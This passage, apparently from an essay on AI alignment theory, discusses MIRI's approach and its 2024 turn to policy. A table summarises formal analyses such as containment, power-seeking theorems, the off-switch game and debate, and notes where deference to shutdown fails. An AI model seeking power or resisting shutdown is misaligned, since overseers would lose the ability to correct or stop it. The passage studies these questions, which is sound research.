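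The value of the theory therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and no theorem about ideal agents can show that. Shah also granted that theory is worth more if people have to get everything right on the first attempt, because they would have less chance to learn from experience, but he was still not convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough without an international effort to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That decision is evidence about how long the work takes, and it comes from people who had every reason to hope for a better answer. It does not affect whether the theorems are true or relevant.

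### Where each analysis stands

For each analysis of AI, the table shows which route its conclusions would have to take to apply to real systems, the assumption it relies on most, and how far anyone has checked that assumption.

| Analysis | Route | Key assumption | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment theorem (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Membership | Containment requires a checker that is right about every program | Proof correct, but it does not cover cautious checkers that block some harmless programs |
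| AIXI (Hutter) | Closeness for its predictions, contrast for its flaws | Unlimited computation, by an agent outside its world | Loose support from language models' predictions; no way to measure a real system's distance from it |
| The $5 and $10 notes (Demski and Garrabrant) | Contrast | The agent acts on proofs about its own choices | Proved; relevance to trained systems unknown |
| Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues) | Membership | Long-run behaviour is what matters | Proved and computable, but far too slow to use |
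| FairBot | Membership | Programs can read each other's code and find the necessary proofs | Computers have checked proofs of cooperation; the length of proof needed in practice is unknown |
| Power-seeking theorems (Turner and colleagues; Tarsney) | Membership | An agent's possible goals can be treated symmetrically | Partly extended to agents that are not optimal; no evidence that real goals are symmetrical |
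| Recovering an agent's knowledge (Richens and Everitt) | Membership, with a bound for imperfect agents | Known goals and good performance after many kinds of change | Proved for unlimited exact tests; open for ordinary experiments |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Closeness | The robot's model is correct and the human knows at least as much as it does | Carey and Garber and colleagues relaxed each assumption and found cases where deference fails |
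| Neutral agents (Thornley) | Membership | Training can produce the required preferences | Partial success in small networks and two small language models |
| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | Closeness | Debaters can find any flaw in an argument | Failed in some experiments with human debaters |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Membership | The questions have stable arguments | Proved; nobody knows how many important questions qualify |
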